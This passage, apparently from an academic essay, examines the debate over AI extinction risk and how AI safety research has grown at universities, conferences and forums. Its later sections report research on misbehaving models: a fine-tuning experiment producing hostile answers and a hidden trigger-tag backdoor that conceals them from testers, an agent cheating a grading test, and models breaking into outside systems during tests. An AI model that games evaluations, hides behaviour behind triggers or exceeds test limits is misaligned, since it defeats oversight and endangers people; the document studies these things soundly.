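AI Impacts' 2022 survey had already found that the typical researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance. But the replies were anonymous, so a professor who read the results still did not know which colleagues were concerned, or whether they would defend anyone who spoke up. The statement's signatures were public, so a reviewer or dean who called the subject science fiction would now be dismissing a concern shared by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, as well as by Hinton, Bengio and perhaps the head of the department.

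The statement probably changed what researchers said more than what they believed. If the signatories had persuaded many of their colleagues, the median in AI Impacts' survey should have risen, but it was 5 per cent again when AI Impacts repeated the survey later in 2023. This fits the identity explanation. However, nobody measured the statement's effect directly, and GPT-4 may also have encouraged people to speak out.

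The organisers clearly expected readers to care who had signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists three Turing Award winners, the writers of several standard textbooks and the two most cited computer scientists, but does not explain how AI might kill everyone. A reader who cannot judge the technical argument has good reason to consider credentials, but they do not replace the argument, on which other experts disagreed.

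Politicians took notice of the statement. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its warning about extinction to the European Parliament, and in November the British government held an international summit on AI safety.

### The case against talking about extinction

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in *The New York Times*, presented the statement chiefly as a warning from people building the technology. Critics distrusted the statement because the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it and their companies continued to develop more powerful systems. Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had gone from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

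*Nature*'s editors argued in June that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". A product that might be powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable to investors, and legislators who focus on future machines may not regulate existing ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise describes the promise of transformative AI as central to companies' "sales pitch for investment".

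The critics' best evidence is that AI is already doing harm that researchers can observe. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, cites governments using facial recognition to track people and faked images of events that never happened. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch pointed to misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. People who live with such systems resemble the residents of Norco, who wanted to know what the refinery was doing to them. On this view, the undone science is research into how existing systems affect people and who should be held responsible for the results.

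Richards and colleagues add that attention is limited, since governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems. They also give an example of a direct conflict. If governments stop companies from releasing models openly, they may reduce the chance of a rogue AI, but they also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small companies to compete with large ones. This example is more persuasive than the general point about attention because a legislator may have to choose between these goals. Richards and colleagues object to making extinction a "global priority", but they do not ask for research on it to stop.

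Three of the four essayists are academics at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and the fourth is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that AI's current problems deserved full attention. Meta's leaders had not signed the statement. Clegg's example suggests that the distraction critique suited Meta, just as talk of extinction may have suited some other companies, so neither side can win the argument by pointing to who benefits.

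### Boundary-work in the other direction

In 2009 Horvitz and Selman associated fear of runaway machines with lay people and novelists. By 2023 critics were using similar language about some of the most distinguished people in computer science. *Nature*'s editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "serious discussion about actual risks". Richards and colleagues began with a "Hollywood plotline", and critics quoted in *The Washington Post* thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. Grba (2025) wrote of "intellectual charlatanism" in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a polemic about speculation on AI. In Gieryn's terms, these were attempts at expulsion.

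Critics could no longer dismiss the people giving the warnings as outsiders to AI, but they could argue that knowing about AI did not qualify someone to predict its social effects. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, told the university that computer scientists "often aren't good judges" of what a technology will do to society and politics. He is partly right, because whether people hand over control to machines depends on companies, armies and laws. The second of Carlsmith's premises, about incentives to deploy AI, is a claim about society, but the third, about how hard it is to build safe systems, is mostly about engineering, so neither profession is competent to judge the whole argument.

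Supporters of the statement drew a boundary too when they advertised their credentials. Richards and colleagues noted that leading figures in AI ethics had signed neither document. They blamed both camps for the split and thought many AI ethics researchers dismissed progress in AI too readily.

Some later critics were more conciliatory. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to "extreme positions" about superintelligence, which they think weaken efforts to govern AI.

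### How sure a critic has to be

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought that *Nature*'s editors had ignored a basic rule of safety. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. An emergency department treats many people who turn out to be well for suspected heart attacks, because missing a real one is much worse than treating a false alarm.

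Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. Price thinks that a danger to everyone alive calls for a much stricter standard, and suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide:

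- Flights per year: 100,000 per day × 365 = 36.5 million
- Flights per serious accident, at three accidents a year: 36.5 million ÷ 3 = about 12 million

Price rounds this to one accident in 10 million flights. The surveyed researchers' median of 5 per cent is 500,000 times higher. Their figure is only an opinion, but a critic who applies this standard can dismiss the danger only if almost certain that the researchers are wrong. Price does not think *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be so sure.

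Richards and colleagues had tried to counter this kind of argument by comparing it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. Price's argument does not depend on an infinite loss, because even a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

Price's argument is stronger against the headline of *Nature*'s editorial, which told people to stop talking about doomsday, than against the *Noema* essay. It shows that a small chance of extinction deserves attention, but not how much money it deserves or whether research would reduce it. Price also gives little weight to the harm a false alarm could do, such as an unnecessary moratorium that delays useful medicines. Astronomers could offer a cheap and useful search, but people who want research on controlling superhuman machines cannot promise as much.

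### Whether people would have time to stop it

Richards and colleagues also argued that extinction is very unlikely. One species wipes out another, they say, by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They argue that AI depends on people for its electricity and chips, so a superintelligent machine would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without people only if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran automatically. People would have to build all this first, and could stop at any stage. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said "don't build one" in response to the threat of a malevolent and all-powerful computer.

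Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will have opportunities to intervene, but think most will be of little use once a superintelligence exists. It might make money on financial markets or persuade people to give it what it needs. This reply assumes the extraordinary abilities that critics doubt. The safest time to intervene is therefore before anyone builds the machine, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that the pause letter was an attempt to do so. The companies ignored it, which suggests that recognising an opportunity to stop is not enough.

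A related argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness or malice, so ordinary measures against those failings will also prevent catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every design error counts as human carelessness, the claim is trivially true and offers no guidance. Finding out which errors would be fatal in a very powerful system may require studying the doomsday scenarios.

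Swoboda and colleagues examined the charge of distraction and found that legislators were still dealing with present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which would have made AI companies responsible for preventing catastrophes. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that there could be some trade-offs, since removing prejudice from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

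Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite the same Californian bill as evidence that fear of catastrophe does influence politics, since the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft it. The two accounts are compatible. The bill took up a good deal of legislators' time and failed, and California passed laws on deepfakes anyway. Nobody knows whether the state would have passed more of them without the bill.

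### Experiments on distraction

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the most direct test so far. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on either extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious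 they would be.

If reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should have rated those harms as less concerning. The table shows the change in those ratings, with a plus sign meaning more concern.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
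| Seriousness (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction critique. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the likelihood that testing so many would produce some striking results by chance. After the correction, the fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The rise of 0.18 was the only change in the table that clearly met the threshold. The headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the third experiment, participants still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

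These results are good evidence that a few alarming articles do not make the public forget about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about research. Participants could raise their ratings of both dangers at once, whereas money a funder spends on one is unavailable for the other. The participants were also members of the public who had just read five short items, while the critics were worried about years of influence on legislators, grant-makers and doctoral students. Hoes herself was cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

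A study of research agendas would have to track grants or people instead. It might compare universities that received large gifts for AI safety with similar ones that did not, and count how many researchers at each worked on discrimination or surveillance before and after the gifts.

### The quality of the scholarly case

Other critics have examined the academic literature on catastrophe. Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) calls human-level AI an "illusion" that distracts from regulating digital technology.

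Bareis and colleagues did a more systematic search in September 2024, looking through two large databases of academic journals for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 188 after removing duplicates and kept 81 that were mainly about the subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each one. The search would have missed technical work that did not use those terms, but 81 papers is still a very small literature for a danger that people had been discussing since the 1960s.

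The reviewers thought much of the literature was poor. Many papers linked loss of control to consciousness or sentience, usually without showing how a machine could acquire either. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Many papers moved from existing AI to a vaguely defined superhuman kind without explaining how one would lead to the other. Papers often gave precise probabilities, which the reviewers thought made guesses look scientifically objective. Hardly any considered the chips, electricity, money and political support that a superhuman AI would need. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that rapid self-improvement would run into physical limits and diminishing returns from research.

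The complaint about consciousness applies to those papers, but the usual argument for loss of control does not require a conscious machine. The databases also left out some of the most influential versions of that argument, because Bostrom and Russell wrote books and Carlsmith's report did not appear in a journal. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover everything. They seldom say how many papers had each fault, and they want researchers to pay more attention to present conditions, so another team might have judged the same papers less harshly.

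Even so, the review supports the judgement explanation. A computer scientist who looked up the subject in respectable journals would have found much loose speculation and might sensibly have gone back to other work. But the literature may have been weak partly because so few computer scientists had contributed to it or reviewed it.

The critics' case had received no more scrutiny. Swoboda and colleagues found that objections to the catastrophe argument appeared mostly in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, and that hardly any scholars had developed them rigorously.

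## University research on AI safety since ChatGPT

Bareis and colleagues found only 81 journal papers that were mainly about existential risk from AI. But research labelled AI safety has grown very quickly at computer science conferences since ChatGPT, though little of it directly concerns catastrophe. Estimates of its share of AI research range from about 2 to more than 12 per cent, depending on the definition of safety and the papers counted.

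### Growth at the machine-learning conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has the longest yearly series. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. It counted papers as safety research if they were about advanced AI systems and the danger that these systems will pursue unintended goals. It put papers on fairness, false statements by models and the reliability of ordinary systems in other classes.

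| Year | Papers on safety | Share of all papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The 2025 conferences had 744 safety papers, but would have had about 120 if safety had kept its 2022 share. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Authors submitted most of the 2024 papers between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, so they probably began the work after ChatGPT came out.

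Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar rise at ten conferences, including some on language technology and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). This count is not fully independent of the previous one, because both used versions of the same language model, DeepSeek. Silva also ran a sample through a different model, and the results matched in 85 per cent of cases on whether safety or ethics was a real aim of the paper.

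Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count. Only 28 dealt with scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological weapons, or controlling untrustworthy models. The LessWrong team found 101 papers on these four topics among its 2,328 safety papers. By either count, the four topics make up less than 5 per cent of the safety research at these conferences.

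Some of that other work may still reduce the risk of catastrophe. Interpretability research, for example, might one day reveal that a model is hiding its aims. But people also study interpretability because they are curious about how models work or want to fix a product, and an abstract rarely shows which motive an author had. The LessWrong team wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this badly and that even people could disagree.

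The team also searched the full texts for ties to specialist safety organisations and funders. It found them in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. Open Philanthropy, by far the most common philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of about 2,300 papers. Even if the team missed about a tenth of the ties, as it estimates, most of the growth came from researchers outside this network, which counts against the view that a few donors created the growth.

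Researchers may instead have taken up safety because language models were in fashion. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publications, counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models between 2019 and 2024. Someone who already studied language models could write a safety paper without changing field. Incentives can therefore explain part of the growth in safety research, but the incentive was probably easier publication more often than a safety grant.

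### Safety and ethics in the same conferences

The number of AI ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, when safety papers overtook them with 1,282. Ethics kept a share of between 5 and 7 per cent, although its share fell to 4.2 per cent at the machine-learning and language conferences alone. Silva argues that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics, but these figures don't support the claim that safety has driven out research on present harms. They can't show how much faster ethics would have grown without safety research.

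Silva also found that about 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts, and that none of the safety abstracts names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the classifier counted most research on social bias as ethics. But safety methods can themselves cause such harm. For example, some toxic-language filters work worse for speakers of African American English, and researchers who study this usually present it as a question of ethics.

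AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the connections between the two groups.

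### Why the percentages differ

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts far more safety research than the conference studies do. It estimates that about 45,000 safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, and that output grew by 312 per cent over the period. These articles still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research, because the rest of the field was growing too.

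The total is large because the definition is broad. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* covers any research on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. This includes robustness, explainability, testing and bias, but usually not privacy or public policy. The main clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include gender bias and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from.

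In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a working paper from the Social Science Research Council, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from six American universities and five companies. They found that 1,178 of these, or 12.5 per cent, were on safety and reliability. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, safety made up about 12 per cent of the universities' output and 16 per cent of the companies'.

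These figures don't show that leading institutions are six times as interested in safety as everyone else, because they are shares of different sets of papers. ETO counts all AI research in English, including work on farm robots and tumour detection, while Strauss and colleagues count only papers on language models and similar systems from eleven institutions. A study of whether a tumour detector works at a second hospital can count as safety research for ETO, but would normally be missing from Strauss and colleagues' sample. A Tsinghua University paper on deceptive language models would be missing too, because Tsinghua is not one of the eleven.

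| Papers examined | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI research in English, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 2% |
| Generative AI at eleven institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |
| Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |

The definition also affects the trend. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, which was 21 per cent of the world total. ETO also says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10 per cent of AI research in those years. From these figures one can estimate the share of safety:

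- Safety articles: 11,829 ÷ 0.21 = about 56,000
- All AI articles: 200,000 ÷ 0.10 = about 2,000,000
- Share: 56,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 2.8%

Safety has stayed between 2 and 3 per cent of AI research under the broad definition, but its share at the leading conferences has risen about twenty-five-fold under the LessWrong team's narrower one. Universities were already doing a great deal of work on robustness and bias before ChatGPT, and the rapid growth since then has been in research on the behaviour of advanced models.

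### Useful work under other names

In 2020, some people in effective altruism argued that their movement undercounted university research relevant to AI safety. When its members called AI safety neglected, they usually meant that few people worked on it by name. They left out academics whose research on robustness, verification or transparency might also help control a very capable system.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Estimates of the number of academics working on AI were around 90,000. Suppose that 2 per cent of their work was relevant, and that relevant work done for another purpose was worth only a fifth as much as work aimed at the problem. The universities' contribution would then equal:

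90,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 360 full-time safety researchers

Fewer than 100 people had posted on the movement's main research forum in the previous two years, and many of them had other jobs. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, however. Critics within the movement also thought that work done for another purpose might be worth far less than a fifth. If it lost 98 per cent of its value, the figure of 360 researchers would fall to 36. The critics doubted that anyone would solve the hardest problems by accident.

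The disagreement is about whether methods developed for today's systems will still work on much more capable ones. Critch and Krueger mentioned extinction because of the same question. Nobody can settle the disagreement by counting papers. The people who made the argument also expected universities to eventually produce far more safety research than effective altruists, and the conference figures suggest that they were right about quantity.

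### Experiments on language models

Before language models became capable, most experiments on AI safety used simple simulated worlds. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that much of the research concerned safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without doing too much damage. An agent that moves blocks around a grid can have a badly chosen goal, but it cannot lie about its plans or notice that someone is testing it.

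Language models can follow instructions, write out their reasoning and use other software, so researchers could now study behaviour that had been only hypothetical. Examples include deception, reward gaming (called reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*) and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere.

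*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* describes a test that illustrates reward gaming. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues give an AI agent an unfinished language model, a fixed amount of computing power and web access, and ask it to improve the model. They grade only the model the agent hands back, so the agent can cheat by passing off a downloaded model as its own work.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues from a non-profit and several universities, reported a well-known experiment on unintended effects of training. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, and in some it said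 that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

The team then looked for the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code had little or no effect when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect apparently depended on the assistant in the examples quietly harming the user. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular tag. The resulting model gave hostile answers about half the time with the tag and almost never without it, so a tester who didn't know about the tag would have thought the model was safe.

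This bears on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. A small amount of training on one task changed the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, and the change was hidden in the version with the tag. But the team had chosen the eight questions because they brought out the effect, which was weaker on a wider set of questions. The model's statements that AI should enslave people may also be imitations of villains in its training data, and the experiment did not show that the model would act on them.

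*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, examines how experiments make "speculative risks about rogue AI tangible". It lists "existence proofs" and "stress tests" among the techniques. An existence proof shows that something can happen under conditions a researcher chose. It is weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use, which a reader needs to know to estimate the danger.

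Some researchers think the experimenters find more in the models' behaviour than the evidence supports. A paper quoted in Transformer compares research on scheming AI with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. The paper warns that people worried about AI "may be naturally prone to over-interpret" its behaviour, especially when they belong to the same close community. Comparisons like those in the insecure-code experiment partly answer this criticism, because they could have shown that the effect had an innocent cause.

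Language models are good evidence that much of AI safety research was not workable before them, but they do not fully explain why the research grew when it did. OpenAI began giving outsiders access to GPT-3 in 2020, at first only to selected applicants, yet the three conferences accepted just 48 safety papers in 2022. GPT-3 was too weak for many of the later experiments, but researchers could have started on simpler ones. ChatGPT probably made the subject seem urgent and respectable, as well as feasible.

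Besides the attack on Hugging Face, companies reported several other cases in 2026 of models breaking into outside computer systems during tests. None was a controlled experiment, so there was no comparison that would isolate the cause. The testers had generally asked the models to attack something, so the incidents reveal little about what models would do without such a request. They do show that a model can go beyond the limits of a test without anyone intending it, behavior that critics could previously attribute to contrived experiments. University researchers have to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts.

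### Computing power, closed models and pay

Universities developed many of the methods behind modern AI but can no longer afford to build the strongest systems. Transformer reports that training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Many safety experiments are far cheaper, because a researcher can pay a company for access to a finished model. But a university can't test a new training method at full scale, or watch how deception develops while a leading company trains its model.

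Access to a finished model also has limits. Betley and colleagues could retrain GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sold, but they could not examine its internal workings. They repeated the experiment on open models, which anyone can download and inspect, and found a weaker effect. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models, but some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

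Companies also keep the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues found that only 6 per cent of the universities' papers and 4 per cent of the companies' dealt with areas they considered high-risk, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. Their search used a short list of keywords and must have missed some papers. They blame the universities' lack of data, but the companies had the data and devoted an even smaller share of their papers to these areas, so access can't be the whole explanation. Companies also have a reason not to publicise harm from their own products.

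Strauss and colleagues want companies to share limited samples with approved academics in return for some legal protection. They compare this to how banks report suspicious transactions. Their project campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies and would benefit from such a rule, but so would anyone trying to check a company's safety claims.

Company papers also receive more citations on average. In the same sample, the five companies published fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the six universities but received about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the universities. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations than any of the universities. Under ETO's broader definition, universities and research academies publish the most, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024.

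Higher pay also draws researchers away from universities. The average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Researchers who join companies may find it harder to publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research offer more freedom than companies and work faster than universities, but most depend on donors.

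Many students still want to work on AI safety. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called it a "super, super hot topic" and said academia had no shortage of interested students.

### Slow and unreliable review

Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said three months in AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". A researcher who tests a new model may find that its developer has replaced it before the paper appears.

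Peer review also misses serious mistakes. *Position* (2025), which argues that machine-learning conferences should have a separate track for refutations, gives an example from alignment training. A 2020 OpenAI paper included a formula for how far a model's answers move from its original behaviour when people repeatedly select the best of several. The formula was supposed to be exact but gave only a loose upper limit, and later researchers used it to study how models exploit flaws in their reward.

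AI is now adding to the reviewers' work. *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (Raffel, 2026) reports that coding agents can produce a plausible workshop paper in a few hours with very little human help. Some reviewers also hand their reviewing to chatbots, a practice ICML has condemned. If papers become this easy to write, the number of safety papers will be a weaker measure of how much effort researchers put into the subject.

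### Institutions outside the universities

People worried about losing control of AI had developed their own ways of doing research long before researchers at academic conferences took an interest. In their ethnography of the AI safety community, Ahmed and colleagues find that online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions hold the community together. They describe a hypothetical student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on a forum, takes a job at an AI company, and later sees the community's ideas influence governments.

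These institutions do much of what universities do elsewhere. LessWrong and its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, publish research and let readers criticise it within hours. To join the Forum, a researcher has to win the trust of existing members, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. Prizes reward answers to particular questions without requiring a degree or a position. Forecasts of when very capable machines will arrive help members decide what to work on, as grant panels often do in academic science.

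The best-known training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), operates outside the universities and matches people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. MATS led 48 of the academic conference papers in the LessWrong count, slightly more than Mila or Google DeepMind, although the counting method favoured organisations other than companies.

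*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* describes AI safety as a "space between fields", in which universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people and money. It finds that researchers with mixed credentials connect the academic and commercial parts. On this view, the field's uncertain boundaries are useful rather than a sign of immaturity or dishonesty. They may also make it hard to know who is responsible for checking results.

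### Whether safety researchers were kept out

Academics and the early AI safety community were suspicious of each other. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post that urges safety researchers to publish more academic papers, says the early community thought universities were not ready to create the field. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

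In a forum post, *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) reconstructed several conversations in which he urged safety researchers outside universities to submit their work to machine-learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they did not know how to write conference papers. When he suggested that they learn or hire someone, they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

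None of these researchers said that reviewers had rejected their work. Krueger concluded that the problem was their incentives, and that donors should pay only researchers who explained their results to outsiders. Researchers outside universities had little reason to write papers because their donors did not ask for them. The usual incentive explanation instead concerns university researchers, who had little reason to study the danger because that work did not lead to papers.

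Krueger also suggested, "cynically", that not publishing protects researchers from competition, since outsiders have to come to them and more skilled people are less likely to prove them wrong. Several readers rejected this. One replied that forum posts are free to read, and that the researchers had probably just decided, rightly or wrongly, that academic papers were not worth the time. Krueger answered that he was only describing the effect of what they did, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

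Exclusion played some part. One reader showed forum articles to people in machine learning, who said they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason. Others found the articles too far from code and mathematics to judge. Moderators of an online archive for scientific papers also rejected some forum posts converted into papers, although another contributor thought people had prepared them too hastily.

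Astronomers had a stronger case than AI safety researchers for saying they had been shut out, because Chapman and Morrison could point to rejected submissions. Many safety researchers apparently never submitted their work. The conference counts include only accepted papers, so they cannot show whether reviewers treated those who did submit unfairly. This evidence suggests that by 2023 most of the separation was voluntary, but that years of dismissal had made it an easy choice.

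Critics of AI safety also feel shut out of computer science. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of a journal issue that included the study by Ahmed and colleagues, who argue that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If the editors are right, neither side's work gets a neutral review at university journals and conferences.

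### Insularity and speed

Working separately has made some of the research worse. Specialists in language technology complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods because they did not read the academic literature. One of Krueger's readers, who writes for both forums and journals, thought reviewers would quickly recognise that some forum research repeats earlier work. Transformer also found that funders and researchers in the San Francisco area often live and work together, and a community that close can mistake agreement among friends for independent confirmation.

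Defenders of the forums reply that academic customs would slow the work and direct it towards the wrong problems. In the debate under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one of them conceded that universities might solve alignment in a hundred years, "but we need it in 10". He argued that professors have to publish regularly, so they choose small problems they can study on existing systems. Another pointed out that much of the progress in understanding how models work internally had come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The post's author answered that university researchers had invented two of the most widely used methods for explaining a model's decisions.

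Counts of conference papers give some support to the complaint that academic safety research focuses on small problems. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated measurements and that very few concerned control or scheming. But measurable results also let outsiders find mistakes, and forum research that they cannot test is not necessarily closer to solving the larger problem.

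The argument from speed depends on powerful AI arriving soon, and many forecasts of this come from the same community. The summary of *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview with the ethnography's lead author, describes the community as sustained by a "spiral of reproduced urgency". This criticism is too simple for 2026, when many researchers outside the community also expect rapid progress. Even so, urgency is a reason to share results before peer review, but it does not excuse researchers from writing clearly or citing earlier work, which they can do without delaying their results. Betley and colleagues posted their experiment online in February 2025, and ICML published it that summer.
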